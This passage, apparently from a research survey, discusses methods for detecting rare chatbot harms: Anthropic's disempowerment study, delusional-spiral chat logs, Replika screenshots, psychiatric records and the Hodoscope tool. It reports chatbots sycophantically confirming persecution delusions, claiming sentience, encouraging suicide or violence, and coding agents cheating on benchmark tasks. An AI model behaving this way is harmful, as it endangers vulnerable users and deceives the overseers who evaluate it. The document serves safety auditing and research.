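Other methods use signals from inside the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses in parallel and periodically shift computation towards unfinished responses that seem likely to produce the rare outcome. They weight each response so that this extra sampling does not inflate the final probability. The method saves computation only if the internal signals predict the outcome. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates how much probability lies in the region of a model's internal activity that produces the rare event. Outside researchers cannot use either method on ChatGPT without access to its internal workings.

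All of these techniques assume that the analyst can run the model repeatedly on chosen prompts. They are therefore suitable for estimating how often ChatGPT gives unsafe help with self-harm, provided the prompts resemble real ones. They cannot improve OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, because that figure depends on how real users behave, and rerunning the model provides no more data about them.

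## Anthropic's disempowerment study: screening before clustering

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers to screen about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It then clustered only those in which relying on Claude might undermine the user's own judgement. The screening came first because clustering tends to lose rare conversations. Clustering the selected conversations can describe what happens in them, whereas OpenAI's counts only estimate how many users show signs of a hazard.

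### Three potentials and four amplifying factors

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, or what they did after closing the app. The researchers therefore mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, which they divide into three kinds:

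- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude's replies could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a suspicion that Claude cannot check.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner.

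A conversation can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient, which is dangerous only if the doctor acts against the patient's interests.

They also rated four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. These are treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or complete isolation.

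Each of the seven categories has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. In one example of severe reality distortion potential, a user believes that their dead mother is sending them instructions. Over more than 40 messages, Claude confirms that the instructions are real and tells the user to follow her financial advice. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be rated mild. Roleplay that the user knows is fiction does not count.

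### The four stages

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screens every conversation and excludes those with almost no bearing on disempowerment, such as debugging and looking up facts. Its instructions are to keep a conversation when in doubt. It kept 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rates the remaining conversations in all seven categories.
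3. Opus writes a structured description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. For the three potentials, this covers both what the user did and what Claude did.
4. As in Clio, k-means groups the embeddings of these descriptions, and a language model summarises each group without identifying anyone.

To test the screen, the researchers ran both Haiku's screen and Opus's full ratings on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Haiku kept about 88% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe in any category, but lost more of the mild cases. This is a good result for a cheap filter, but it measures agreement between two Claude models, so it doesn't count cases that both missed. The feedback conversations also differed from ordinary ones. Haiku kept 21.6% of them, about three times the share it kept in the main sample, so its recall in the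 main sample may be different.

The test of the ratings was much smaller. One person labelled 50 English conversations in all seven categories, which gave 350 ratings. Opus matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient standard, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe".

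Fifty conversations are also too few to establish how often Opus wrongly gives a severe rating. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen, as having severe reality distortion potential, so a 1% error rate on the harmless ones would produce nearly the whole count. Even if Opus made no such mistakes on 50 harmless conversations, that would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 6%.

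The screen makes this problem less severe. If Opus had rated all 1.5 million conversations, an error rate of only 0.076% would have produced as many false alarms.

### How common the patterns were

| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
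| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

*Approximate shares of conversations, from Anthropic's summary of the study.*

Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Severe vulnerability was about four times as common, but its broad definition includes any suicidal thoughts, an active eating disorder or ongoing physical abuse.

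Severe authority projection was more common than moderate, which is odd for a severity scale. This is probably because addressing Claude as "Master" is one of the signs of the severe level, so this habit alone can get a user rated severe.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. One group of users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no case of a user regretting a value judgement taken from Claude. This is very weak evidence that such regret doesn't happen, because they had no confirmed example on which to test the classifier, and it could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it.

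The rates varied widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for healthcare and for society and culture.

Haiku's instructions tell it to "focus on dynamics, not domain", meaning how the user relates to Claude and what state the user is in. Screening by subject and keeping only the conversations about relationships would miss every case that began with a question about work or a faulty phone. It would also keep many unaffected conversations, since about 92% of those about relationships were unaffected.

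### What screening does to the numbers

Opus rated about 7,200 conversations moderate or severe for reality distortion potential, and k-means divided their descriptions into 132 clusters. The average cluster therefore had about 55 conversations, or roughly one in every 27,000 in the full sample. That is more than five times rarer than explicit suicidal thoughts were in de Wynter's ChatGPT sample.

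| Collection | Conversations | Share held by a group of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 1,499,397 | 0.004% |
| After the screen | 110,233 | 0.05% |
| After the severity ratings | 7,200 | 0.76% |

Screening thus raises the share of a group of 55 about 200-fold, to 0.76%, before clustering begins. That makes the group about as common as the rare themes that modified topic models could find in tests.

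The same reduction makes small groups much easier to separate with k-means, which tends to merge them while splitting large ones. The programming conversations alone numbered about 600,000. By the rough estimate given earlier, k-means would have to split a group of that size into more than 500 pieces before it separated two groups of 55 whose centres were five standard deviations apart. Among the 7,200 selected conversations, about seven pieces would be enough, even if all the other conversations formed one large group.

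Screening also makes the results practical to read. An analyst could read 132 cluster summaries in an afternoon, but the full sample, at 55 conversations per cluster, would have produced about 27,000.

Small clusters also improve the labels. If the labelling model read 50 descriptions per cluster, as Clio's does, it read nearly all the descriptions in an average cluster, so it was unlikely to miss a few unusual conversations.

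The general rule for one round of screening is simple. If the screen keeps a share s of all conversations and a share r of those with some hazard, the hazard's prevalence rises from p to

p × r / s

With r at 88% and s at 7.35%, relevant conversations become 12 times as common. Even a perfect screen could raise their share at most 1/s times, or about 14 times. The severity ratings act as a second screen and account for the rest of the gain.

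The number of clusters, 132, mostly reflects how finely the researchers chose to divide the data. The clusters for value judgements, actions, vulnerability and dependency also averaged about 55 conversations each, which suggests that the researchers set the number of clusters in proportion to the number of conversations. One real pattern could be spread over several clusters, and a cluster could contain more than one pattern. The figure of one in 27,000 therefore also reflects how finely the data were divided, and is not the prevalence of any particular belief.

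### Clustering behaviour instead of subject

One cluster was about persecution. Users presented ordinary events as evidence that somebody was following them or plotting against them, and Claude agreed in emphatic terms such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The supposed plotters included relatives, colleagues, intelligence services and criminal networks. The exchanges usually ran to 30, 50 or more turns. Users treated each confirmation as proof and came back with a larger theory, while Claude rarely questioned their claims or suggested professional help.

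Users who suspected a plot cited technical glitches, social media activity and remarks at work as evidence. Suppose one user asks why a phone battery drains so fast, another asks what a colleague meant by a comment, and a third wants help interpreting a former partner's posts. If Clio clustered their requests, the first would probably be grouped with troubleshooting questions, the second with workplace disputes and the third with breakups. Descriptions of the behaviour in the three conversations would be nearly the same: the user suspects a plot, Claude confirms it, and the user builds on the confirmation. The embeddings of these descriptions would be close together, so k-means could group them.

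These descriptions still include subject matter. Every conversation in this part of the analysis had already been rated moderate or severe for reality distortion potential, so agreement with dubious claims no longer distinguished them. The clusters differ mainly in what Claude agreed with: cosmic identities, medical pseudoscience, supposed breakthroughs in physics, or signs that someone was secretly in love with the user. The clusters for value judgements similarly divide into verdicts on spouses, colleagues and relatives. Screening had removed the ordinary subjects, leaving the differences an auditor would want to know about.

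The rating instructions already listed paranoia and government plots as examples of severe reality distortion potential, so clustering did not discover persecution beliefs on its own. The cluster added a description of how the exchanges unfolded, which a count of severe ratings could not provide. Clustering had also helped to create the categories, though Sharma and colleagues had to choose empowerment as the theme themselves. They had a language model summarise whatever related to empowerment in a set of feedback conversations, clustered the summaries, and used the results together with their own reasoning to draw up the seven categories.

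Anthropic's later *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* supports some of these findings. It reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both subjects are also among those on which Claude agrees most readily in the clusters.

The vulnerability results are even more relevant to rare harms. Several clusters in that category concern suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and one dependency cluster consists of people in an acute suicidal crisis who refuse to contact a crisis line or anyone else and talk only to Claude. A safety team could act on that detail, for instance by changing how Claude responds when a user rejects a crisis line number.

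Clustering the flagged conversations exposed a consistent type of false alarm that the test on 50 conversations had not prevented. The instructions for authority projection exclude users who place themselves above Claude, yet such users formed one of the most common groups among the 539 conversations flagged in that category.

Another cluster contained about 50 requests for complete news articles that would "evade AI detection systems", mostly on military and political topics. Opus had flagged them because users left all the writing to Claude. An auditor might reasonably worry more about who was publishing the articles.

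The researchers also used the clusters to estimate how often behaviours occurred. Opus coded each cluster's summary for behaviours such as flattering the user or inventing facts, and the researchers weighted the codes by cluster size. They found that sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism of reality distortion and that outright invention was rare. That ranking is plausible, but the exact shares are not very reliable. If the summary of a 55-conversation cluster mentions invented facts, this method counts all 55 conversations, even if only 20 contained any. The researchers also noticed during development that summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

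Claims of persecution pose a more basic difficulty, because Opus has only the user's account, which cannot establish whether somebody really is following them. A stalking victim whose fears Claude confirmed too confidently could end up in the same cluster as someone with a delusion. The rating is still defensible as a judgement of Claude, which also had only the user's account, but the cluster's size would be a poor estimate of how many users were delusional.

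### Cases the screen removes

Screening helps only with hazards that the screen recognises. By the formula above, if Haiku keeps less than 7.35% of the conversations with some hazard, that hazard makes up a smaller share of the screened sample than of the full one. If it keeps exactly 7.35%, the share stays the same, but a hazard with 50 cases in the full sample would have about four left, too few to form a cluster of average size. Those four would also need a moderate or severe rating in one of the seven categories to enter the clusters of serious cases.

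Someone might, for example, calmly ask how to take a veterinary sedative, without showing distress, attachment to Claude or a false belief. Haiku was instructed to exclude factual questions and requests for dangerous content, so it could exclude this question on either ground. This is reasonable in a study of disempowerment, but it means that the 132 clusters provide no information about hazards of this kind.

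Sharma and colleagues excluded hate speech, attempts to trick Claude into breaking its rules, and requests for harmful material because, they argue, Claude should not empower people who want to do harm. But a conversation can involve both misuse and disempowerment. A user who is convinced that the neighbours are spying may eventually ask how to hurt them. If Haiku treats the conversation as misuse, the study's prevalences and clusters will omit one of the most dangerous cases of persecution belief. Anthropic could still look for such cases elsewhere, because Haiku is instructed to flag misuse separately.

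Other researchers make similar exclusions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after removing immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. De Wynter found much of WildChat's most disturbing material in sexual and violent conversations, which such a filter would largely remove.

An auditor can check for cases the screen missed by rating a random sample of the conversations it rejected. If Opus rated 100,000 of the 1.39 million excluded conversations and found no severe reality distortion potential, the missed cases would, with 95% confidence, make up less than about 0.003% of the full sample, compared with the 0.076% that the study found. To find hazards outside the seven categories, the auditor would have to ask Opus a more open question, such as whether anything in the conversation could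 lead to serious harm.

Neither check would help with patterns that span several conversations. The study treats each conversation separately, so someone who opens a new chat for every decision may look like a dozen people asking small questions. For its later study of personal guidance, Anthropic filtered one million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. This stops frequent users from dominating the results, but it doesn't track anyone over time.

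### Why the rising trend is uncertain

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used feedback data to look for changes over time. They rated 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which a user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply from about June 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

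Anthropic says in its summary that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations "is increasing over time". This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the people who give feedback, and their reasons for giving it, may have changed during the year.

A change in the mix of subjects can raise the overall rate without any change in Claude. Suppose that 6% of conversations on personal subjects have disempowerment potential, compared with 0.5% of all others. If personal subjects grow from 10% to 15% of the feedback, the overall rate rises from 1.05% to about 1.33%, an increase of about a quarter. In the actual feedback, the share about software fell and the share about high-risk subjects grew. But the rates within the high-risk subjects rose too, so the change in mix cannot explain the whole increase.

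But those subjects are broad. If people who used to ask for gift ideas began asking whether their partners were abusive, the rate within "relationships" would rise even if Claude answered each question as before.

The researchers also suggest that better models may have reduced complaints about basic failures, which would increase the share of everything else. In the published ratings, thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If a drop in ordinary complaints were the only change, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential would have grown by about 11%, for example from 4% to 4.4%. That is probably too little to explain a sharp rise.

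Vulnerability increased the most of the amplifying factors. Moderate vulnerability appeared in about 4% of feedback conversations by November 2025, compared with about 1.8% of the December sample of ordinary conversations. Vulnerability describes the user's circumstances rather than Claude's replies, so its rise suggests that different people were giving feedback or that people had become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude's behaviour may also have changed, but the increase was gradual, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

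Feedback has another weakness for finding these cases, because users tended to like them. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received more thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs did too, so a company that searched its complaints for reality distortion would miss most of it. Ratings fell below average only where users showed signs of having acted on Claude's guidance, or accepted its value judgements, and regretted it.

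Anthropic could separate a change in Claude from a change in its users by having an old model and a new one reply to the same past conversations, as OpenAI did to predict the behaviour of its GPT-5 models. Any difference in how often the two confirmed a false belief would then come from the models. But the comparison would cover only the next reply, and the persecution exchanges typically built up over dozens of turns.

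## Chat logs from people already harmed

The methods described so far search a large collection of conversations for the few dangerous ones. Researchers can also sample by outcome, starting with people who have been harmed and reading their past conversations with the chatbot. This removes much of the search. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* to study delusions, which are fixed beliefs that a person holds despite evidence against them.

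### How chatbot-related delusions came to notice

*KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University, suggested in August 2023 that generative AI could reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. Chatbot users, and especially their relatives, have contacted him with such concerns since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

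The press reports on delusions that Moore and colleagues cite begin in June 2025, with a *New York Times* article about people who spiralled after questioning ChatGPT. Doctors' case reports took longer to appear. Caldwell and Ho submitted theirs, *Machine madness* (2025), in August, and the journal published it on 30 December. Physicians in San Francisco reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis, and PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* describes their report as one of the first detailed clinical accounts. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide.

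No published analysis of company logs appears to have described the pattern before the press did, though the companies may have known more than they published. A review in Psychiatric Times (7 October 2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Twenty days later, OpenAI estimated the shares of users and messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania, but it did not describe how the conversations went. Anthropic's clusters of persecution beliefs came from conversations in December 2025.

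### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues recruited participants from September 2025 to January 2026 with an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded files they could not easily parse and eight logs in languages other than English. They also excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so every log in the final sample shows delusions.

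The 19 logs contain 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine had long discussions of AI sentience. One participant believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to die. This participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

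The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 candidate codes, each defining one behaviour by the user or the chatbot, then reduced them to 28. They chose codes partly by how common the behaviour was in the logs, so a rare behaviour could be left out even in logs from people already harmed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a message needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match. For the codes about self-harm and violence, and a few others, it needed at least 9.

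| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Precision in the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 83% |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 31% |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 75% |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 93% |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 67% |

*Shares are of the chatbot's or the user's messages, averaged over the 19 participants.*

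The chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than the users did. The gap is striking, even though chatbot replies are probably longer and so have more room for an endorsement.

The precision figures are rough because they come from only 12 to 18 flagged messages per code, but they show that some codes are much more trustworthy than others. If only 31% of the flags for grand significance are right, the real share is nearer 12% than 37.5%. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another on that code, so part of the problem is its definition.

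Averaging over participants matters too, because two people sent or received 48% of all the messages. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 22% of their messages across the pooled logs, but in only 9% when each participant counts equally.

### Replies to talk of suicide and violence

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

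| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper gives 17% for encouragement of violence at one point, but a third in its introduction. The 17% is probably the share for discouragement, put in the wrong place.

The chatbots' half of this table is much less certain than the users' half, because the researchers did not check every flagged reply. In their validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of ten replies flagged as facilitating violence and three of ten flagged as facilitating self-harm. If that precision held here, the chatbots would have encouraged self-harm in response to about two of the 69 suicidal messages, and violence in response to eight or nine of the 82 violent ones. Precision may well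 be higher just after someone has threatened violence, and with only ten replies checked per code, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The two codes flagged only 285 replies in total, so the researchers could have read them all.

Some of the cases are beyond doubt. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company for supposedly killing his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then seek retribution. But only two participants sent more than four messages with violent thoughts, and only three sent more than four with suicidal ones, so these percentages may mostly reflect a few people.

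Suicidal messages were still rare, making up 69 of the roughly 181,000 messages the participants sent, or 0.04%. That is close to the 0.05% of messages in which OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts across ChatGPT, although the definitions differ and Moore and colleagues counted only explicit statements. Choosing people by outcome made delusions very common in the collection but left suicidal messages about as rare as in ordinary traffic. A topic model fitted to these logs would most likely have missed the suicidal messages.

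### Sequences over months

Eleven of the logs have dates, and they cover between 346 days and almost three years. Logs this long reveal patterns that no single conversation contains. One user began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character that the chatbot was playing. Another had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot eventually described the result as a form of consciousness. Anthropic's disempowerment study rated each conversation separately, so it would have treated this user's conversations as unrelated.

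The researchers put these histories together by reading the logs. The automated coding uses much less of the sequence of messages, but it can show which kinds of message tend to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot doing the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds of it claiming sentience were 3.9 times the usual odds.

Moore and colleagues also tested whether some behaviours go with longer conversations, using the model

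log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message shows the behaviour, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The ratio e^β₁ compares the number of messages remaining with and without the behaviour. For romantic messages it was above two. The model compares messages at the same fraction of their conversations, so it mostly compares the conversations' total lengths. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, while halfway through one of 20, only 10 do. The ratio could therefore be above two because romance prolongs conversations or because long conversations tend to become romantic, and the researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

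*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) applies a different model to the same logs to ask who influences whom. It compares a version in which each side's delusional messages affect the other's with a version that omits the chatbot's effect on the user:

χ² = 2 × (log-likelihood with the effect − log-likelihood without it) = 2,988

With three extra parameters, chance alone would produce a value above 8 only about one time in twenty. A chatbot's earlier endorsements therefore clearly help to predict the user's later ones. This is good evidence of a feedback loop in these 19 logs, but weaker evidence of causation, because a change of subject could make both sides' messages more delusional. The counts of delusional messages match those of the first study exactly, so that study's labelling errors carry over.

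### Replika screenshots from 2017 to 2023

An earlier study, *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had thought worth posting on Reddit. The screenshots end in March 2023, so the findings concern much earlier models than today's. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. About 29% of the excerpts were classed as harmful.

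| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual advances after the user refuses |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Ignoring a user's distress, or "cheating" |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | Claiming not to feel like an AI |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Self-inflicted harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use or suicide |
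| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it watches the user |

The researchers also sorted the chatbot's part in the harm into four roles, based on who started the harm and how directly the chatbot took part.

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts it | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| User starts it | Facilitator | Enabler |

When a user wrote about wanting to dive off a tall building and Replika replied "LETS DO IT!!!", the chatbot was an enabler, because the user had raised the idea. Distinguishing this from cases where a chatbot raises drugs or violence itself is useful for designing safeguards, since a filter on users' messages would not stop the latter.

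The 29% is a share of screenshots, and people post what shocks or amuses them. Some users gave Replika virtual weapons to see what it would do. Suicide and self-harm account for 304 excerpts, or 0.9% of the collection. Their share of Replika's conversations may be much higher or lower.

Zhang and colleagues coded only the chatbot's behaviour, so none of the six categories is delusion. They classified false claims of human experience as misinformation and discussed uncritical agreement separately as "algorithmic compliance". Moore and colleagues later found both behaviours in the same logs, alongside users' delusional messages.

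### Clinical records

Medical records include diagnoses and earlier illnesses, and researchers can search them without waiting for patients to volunteer. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for keywords related to AI. They kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, read their notes, and found 73 relevant patients among 215,712.

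| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI in a delusion, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

*The Parallel Consultation* points out that "AI psychosis" is a descriptive label, not an established diagnosis. The 61% suggests that people early in a psychotic illness are especially vulnerable, although with 28 patients the true share could be between about 40% and 80%. Doctors may also take a fuller history at a first episode, and so record chatbot use more often.

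A first psychotic episode does not mean the person was previously well. Sixteen of the 28 patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the first-episode patients had been as well. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and amplified existing symptoms in 18.

The researchers found 28 cases among all 215,712 patients (0.013%) and write that this "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages showing signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages.

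The Danish record study used a broader definition of harm and found a higher share. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that researchers at Aarhus searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, or 0.07%, whose mental illness chatbots seemed to have made worse. They counted suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that they searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, so the search would have missed a note that used only another product's name.

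Both studies depend on what clinicians ask and write down. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish cases to greater awareness among staff and expects that many more went undetected. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a high number compared with the 28 cases in the whole centre's records over 40 months. The notes also rarely contain the chats. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would compare patients' logs with their treatment records.

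### Who is missing from the sample

A sample of harmed people shows how often a behaviour occurs among them, while an auditor usually wants to know how often the behaviour leads to harm. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

P(harm | behaviour) = P(behaviour | harm) × P(harm) / P(behaviour)

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience at least five times. If 0.07% of all users develop delusions and 5% of all users see such claims, the risk of delusions among those who see them is 0.95 × 0.0007 / 0.05, or 1.3%. If half of all users see them, the risk is 0.13%, less than twice the average. Moore and colleagues have no logs from unharmed users, so they cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. Even if such logs showed a higher risk among users who see the claims, that might be because people already becoming delusional draw them out.

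The recruitment channel also affects who the victims appear to be. The four participants who gave their ages were between 30 and 55, and the median age in Vanderbilt's "AI psychosis" group was 27.5. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that, in a review of 36 cases from the media, severe outcomes fell disproportionately on adolescents, but journalists have reasons to write about the deaths of teenagers. None of these samples reliably shows who is most at risk.

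Delusions are especially hard to study through self-report, because someone who still believes that a chatbot has revealed a new physics has no reason to answer a survey about harm. The sample favours people who have since come to doubt their beliefs, or whose relatives stepped in. Other victims tell nobody. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman whose parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was suicidal, so her therapist's notes would presumably not have shown it. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop.

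### Turning the codes into a classifier

The log study's codebook may be its most useful product for an auditor, because a classifier could use the same definitions. The code for a chatbot claiming a unique connection, for example, requires an explicit contrast with other people, so "I'm the only one who gets you" counts but "You're my everything" does not. Over three rounds, the team compared Gemini's answers for each code with their own, looked at the disagreements and rewrote the definition. An auditor could apply the revised definitions to a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how common each behaviour is, which can't be estimated from the 19 logs.

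Gemini's error rates would have to be measured again before it was used on ordinary traffic. In the human check, eight of the 12 user messages it flagged did endorse a delusion, and it found 80% of the messages that did. If both figures held throughout the logs, Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the other user messages. At that rate, if one message in 10,000 were delusional, only about one flag in 700 would be correct. Ordinary messages, such as those about recipes, are easier to classify, but as with OpenAI's counts, even a much lower error rate would leave most flags wrong. Moore and colleagues sensibly recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

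Counting flags across a conversation would help more than judging each message alone. At the rate in these logs, a conversation with 20 user messages would contain about three delusional ones. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% per message and errors were independent, about one in a million ordinary conversations of that length would have three or more false flags. In practice, some conversations, such as those with novelists, would have several false flags, but requiring three would still remove most isolated mistakes.

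The same team has also used this work to test models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, which a developer could do before releasing a model.

Definitions drawn from past victims will fit some future cases better than others. Several codes cover talk of awakening, resonance, spirals and emergence, which filled these mostly GPT-4o logs. If a chatbot convinces a user that colleagues are plotting against them, the user may use none of those words. The general code for delusional thinking could still apply, but only if the plot is "extremely implausible", and a classifier that reads four messages at a time has little basis for judging its plausibility.

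## Hodoscope: comparing groups of transcripts

No classifier covers a problem that nobody has described yet. One way to find such problems is to compare groups of transcripts and look for whatever is over-represented in one of them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, April 2026) presents a tool that does this. The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested it on coding agents, not on conversations with the public, so its use on chat logs is still speculative.

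Topic models find what is common in the collection as a whole and outlier detectors find what is unusual, so both can miss misbehaviour that falls in between. If one model cheats on a fifth of its tasks, the cheating is too common to be an outlier but may be too rare to get its own topic. It stands out when that model's transcripts are compared with those of models that don't cheat.

### From transcripts to a reading list

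Hodoscope works in five steps:

1. It splits each transcript into single actions, such as one command or one edit to a file. A language model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, covering what the agent did and apparently why. The description omits the names of files and projects, so that similar actions in different projects get similar descriptions.
2. It embeds the descriptions and places them on a two-dimensional map. So that the largest group doesn't determine the layout, it first copies actions from the smaller groups until all groups are equally large. It discards the copies afterwards.
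3. For each group, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map.
4. It subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. It ranks the actions for a person to read, favouring those that lie where the difference is large and far from actions already on the list. The second condition keeps the reader from getting 20 examples of one behaviour in a row.

In words, the density difference for a group at some point on the map is the group's own density there minus the average density of all the other groups. In symbols, with K groups and f for density,

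Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p)

where the sum runs over every group h other than g. Suppose three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.08 at some point. The difference for the first group is 0.30 − 0.06, or 0.24. If all three densities were 0.30, the difference would be zero, however harmful the behaviour was.

The reader has to judge whether a behaviour is bad, because the tool can't distinguish cheating from a harmless difference in how a model fixes bugs. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, nearly all of it for the descriptions.

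### How much a reviewer had to read

Zhong and colleagues evaluated Hodoscope by counting how many actions a reviewer would read, in the suggested order, up to and including the first confirmed problem. Precision and recall are a poor fit for a tool that only suggests what to read. The count is a sensible measure when reviewers' reading time is the main constraint.

| Test | Groups compared | Problem's share of actions | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Random order |
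|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | One model and 14 others | 17.3% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Impossible and ordinary tasks, same model | 1.1% | 4 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | One model and four others | 3.3% | 3 | 87 | 29 |

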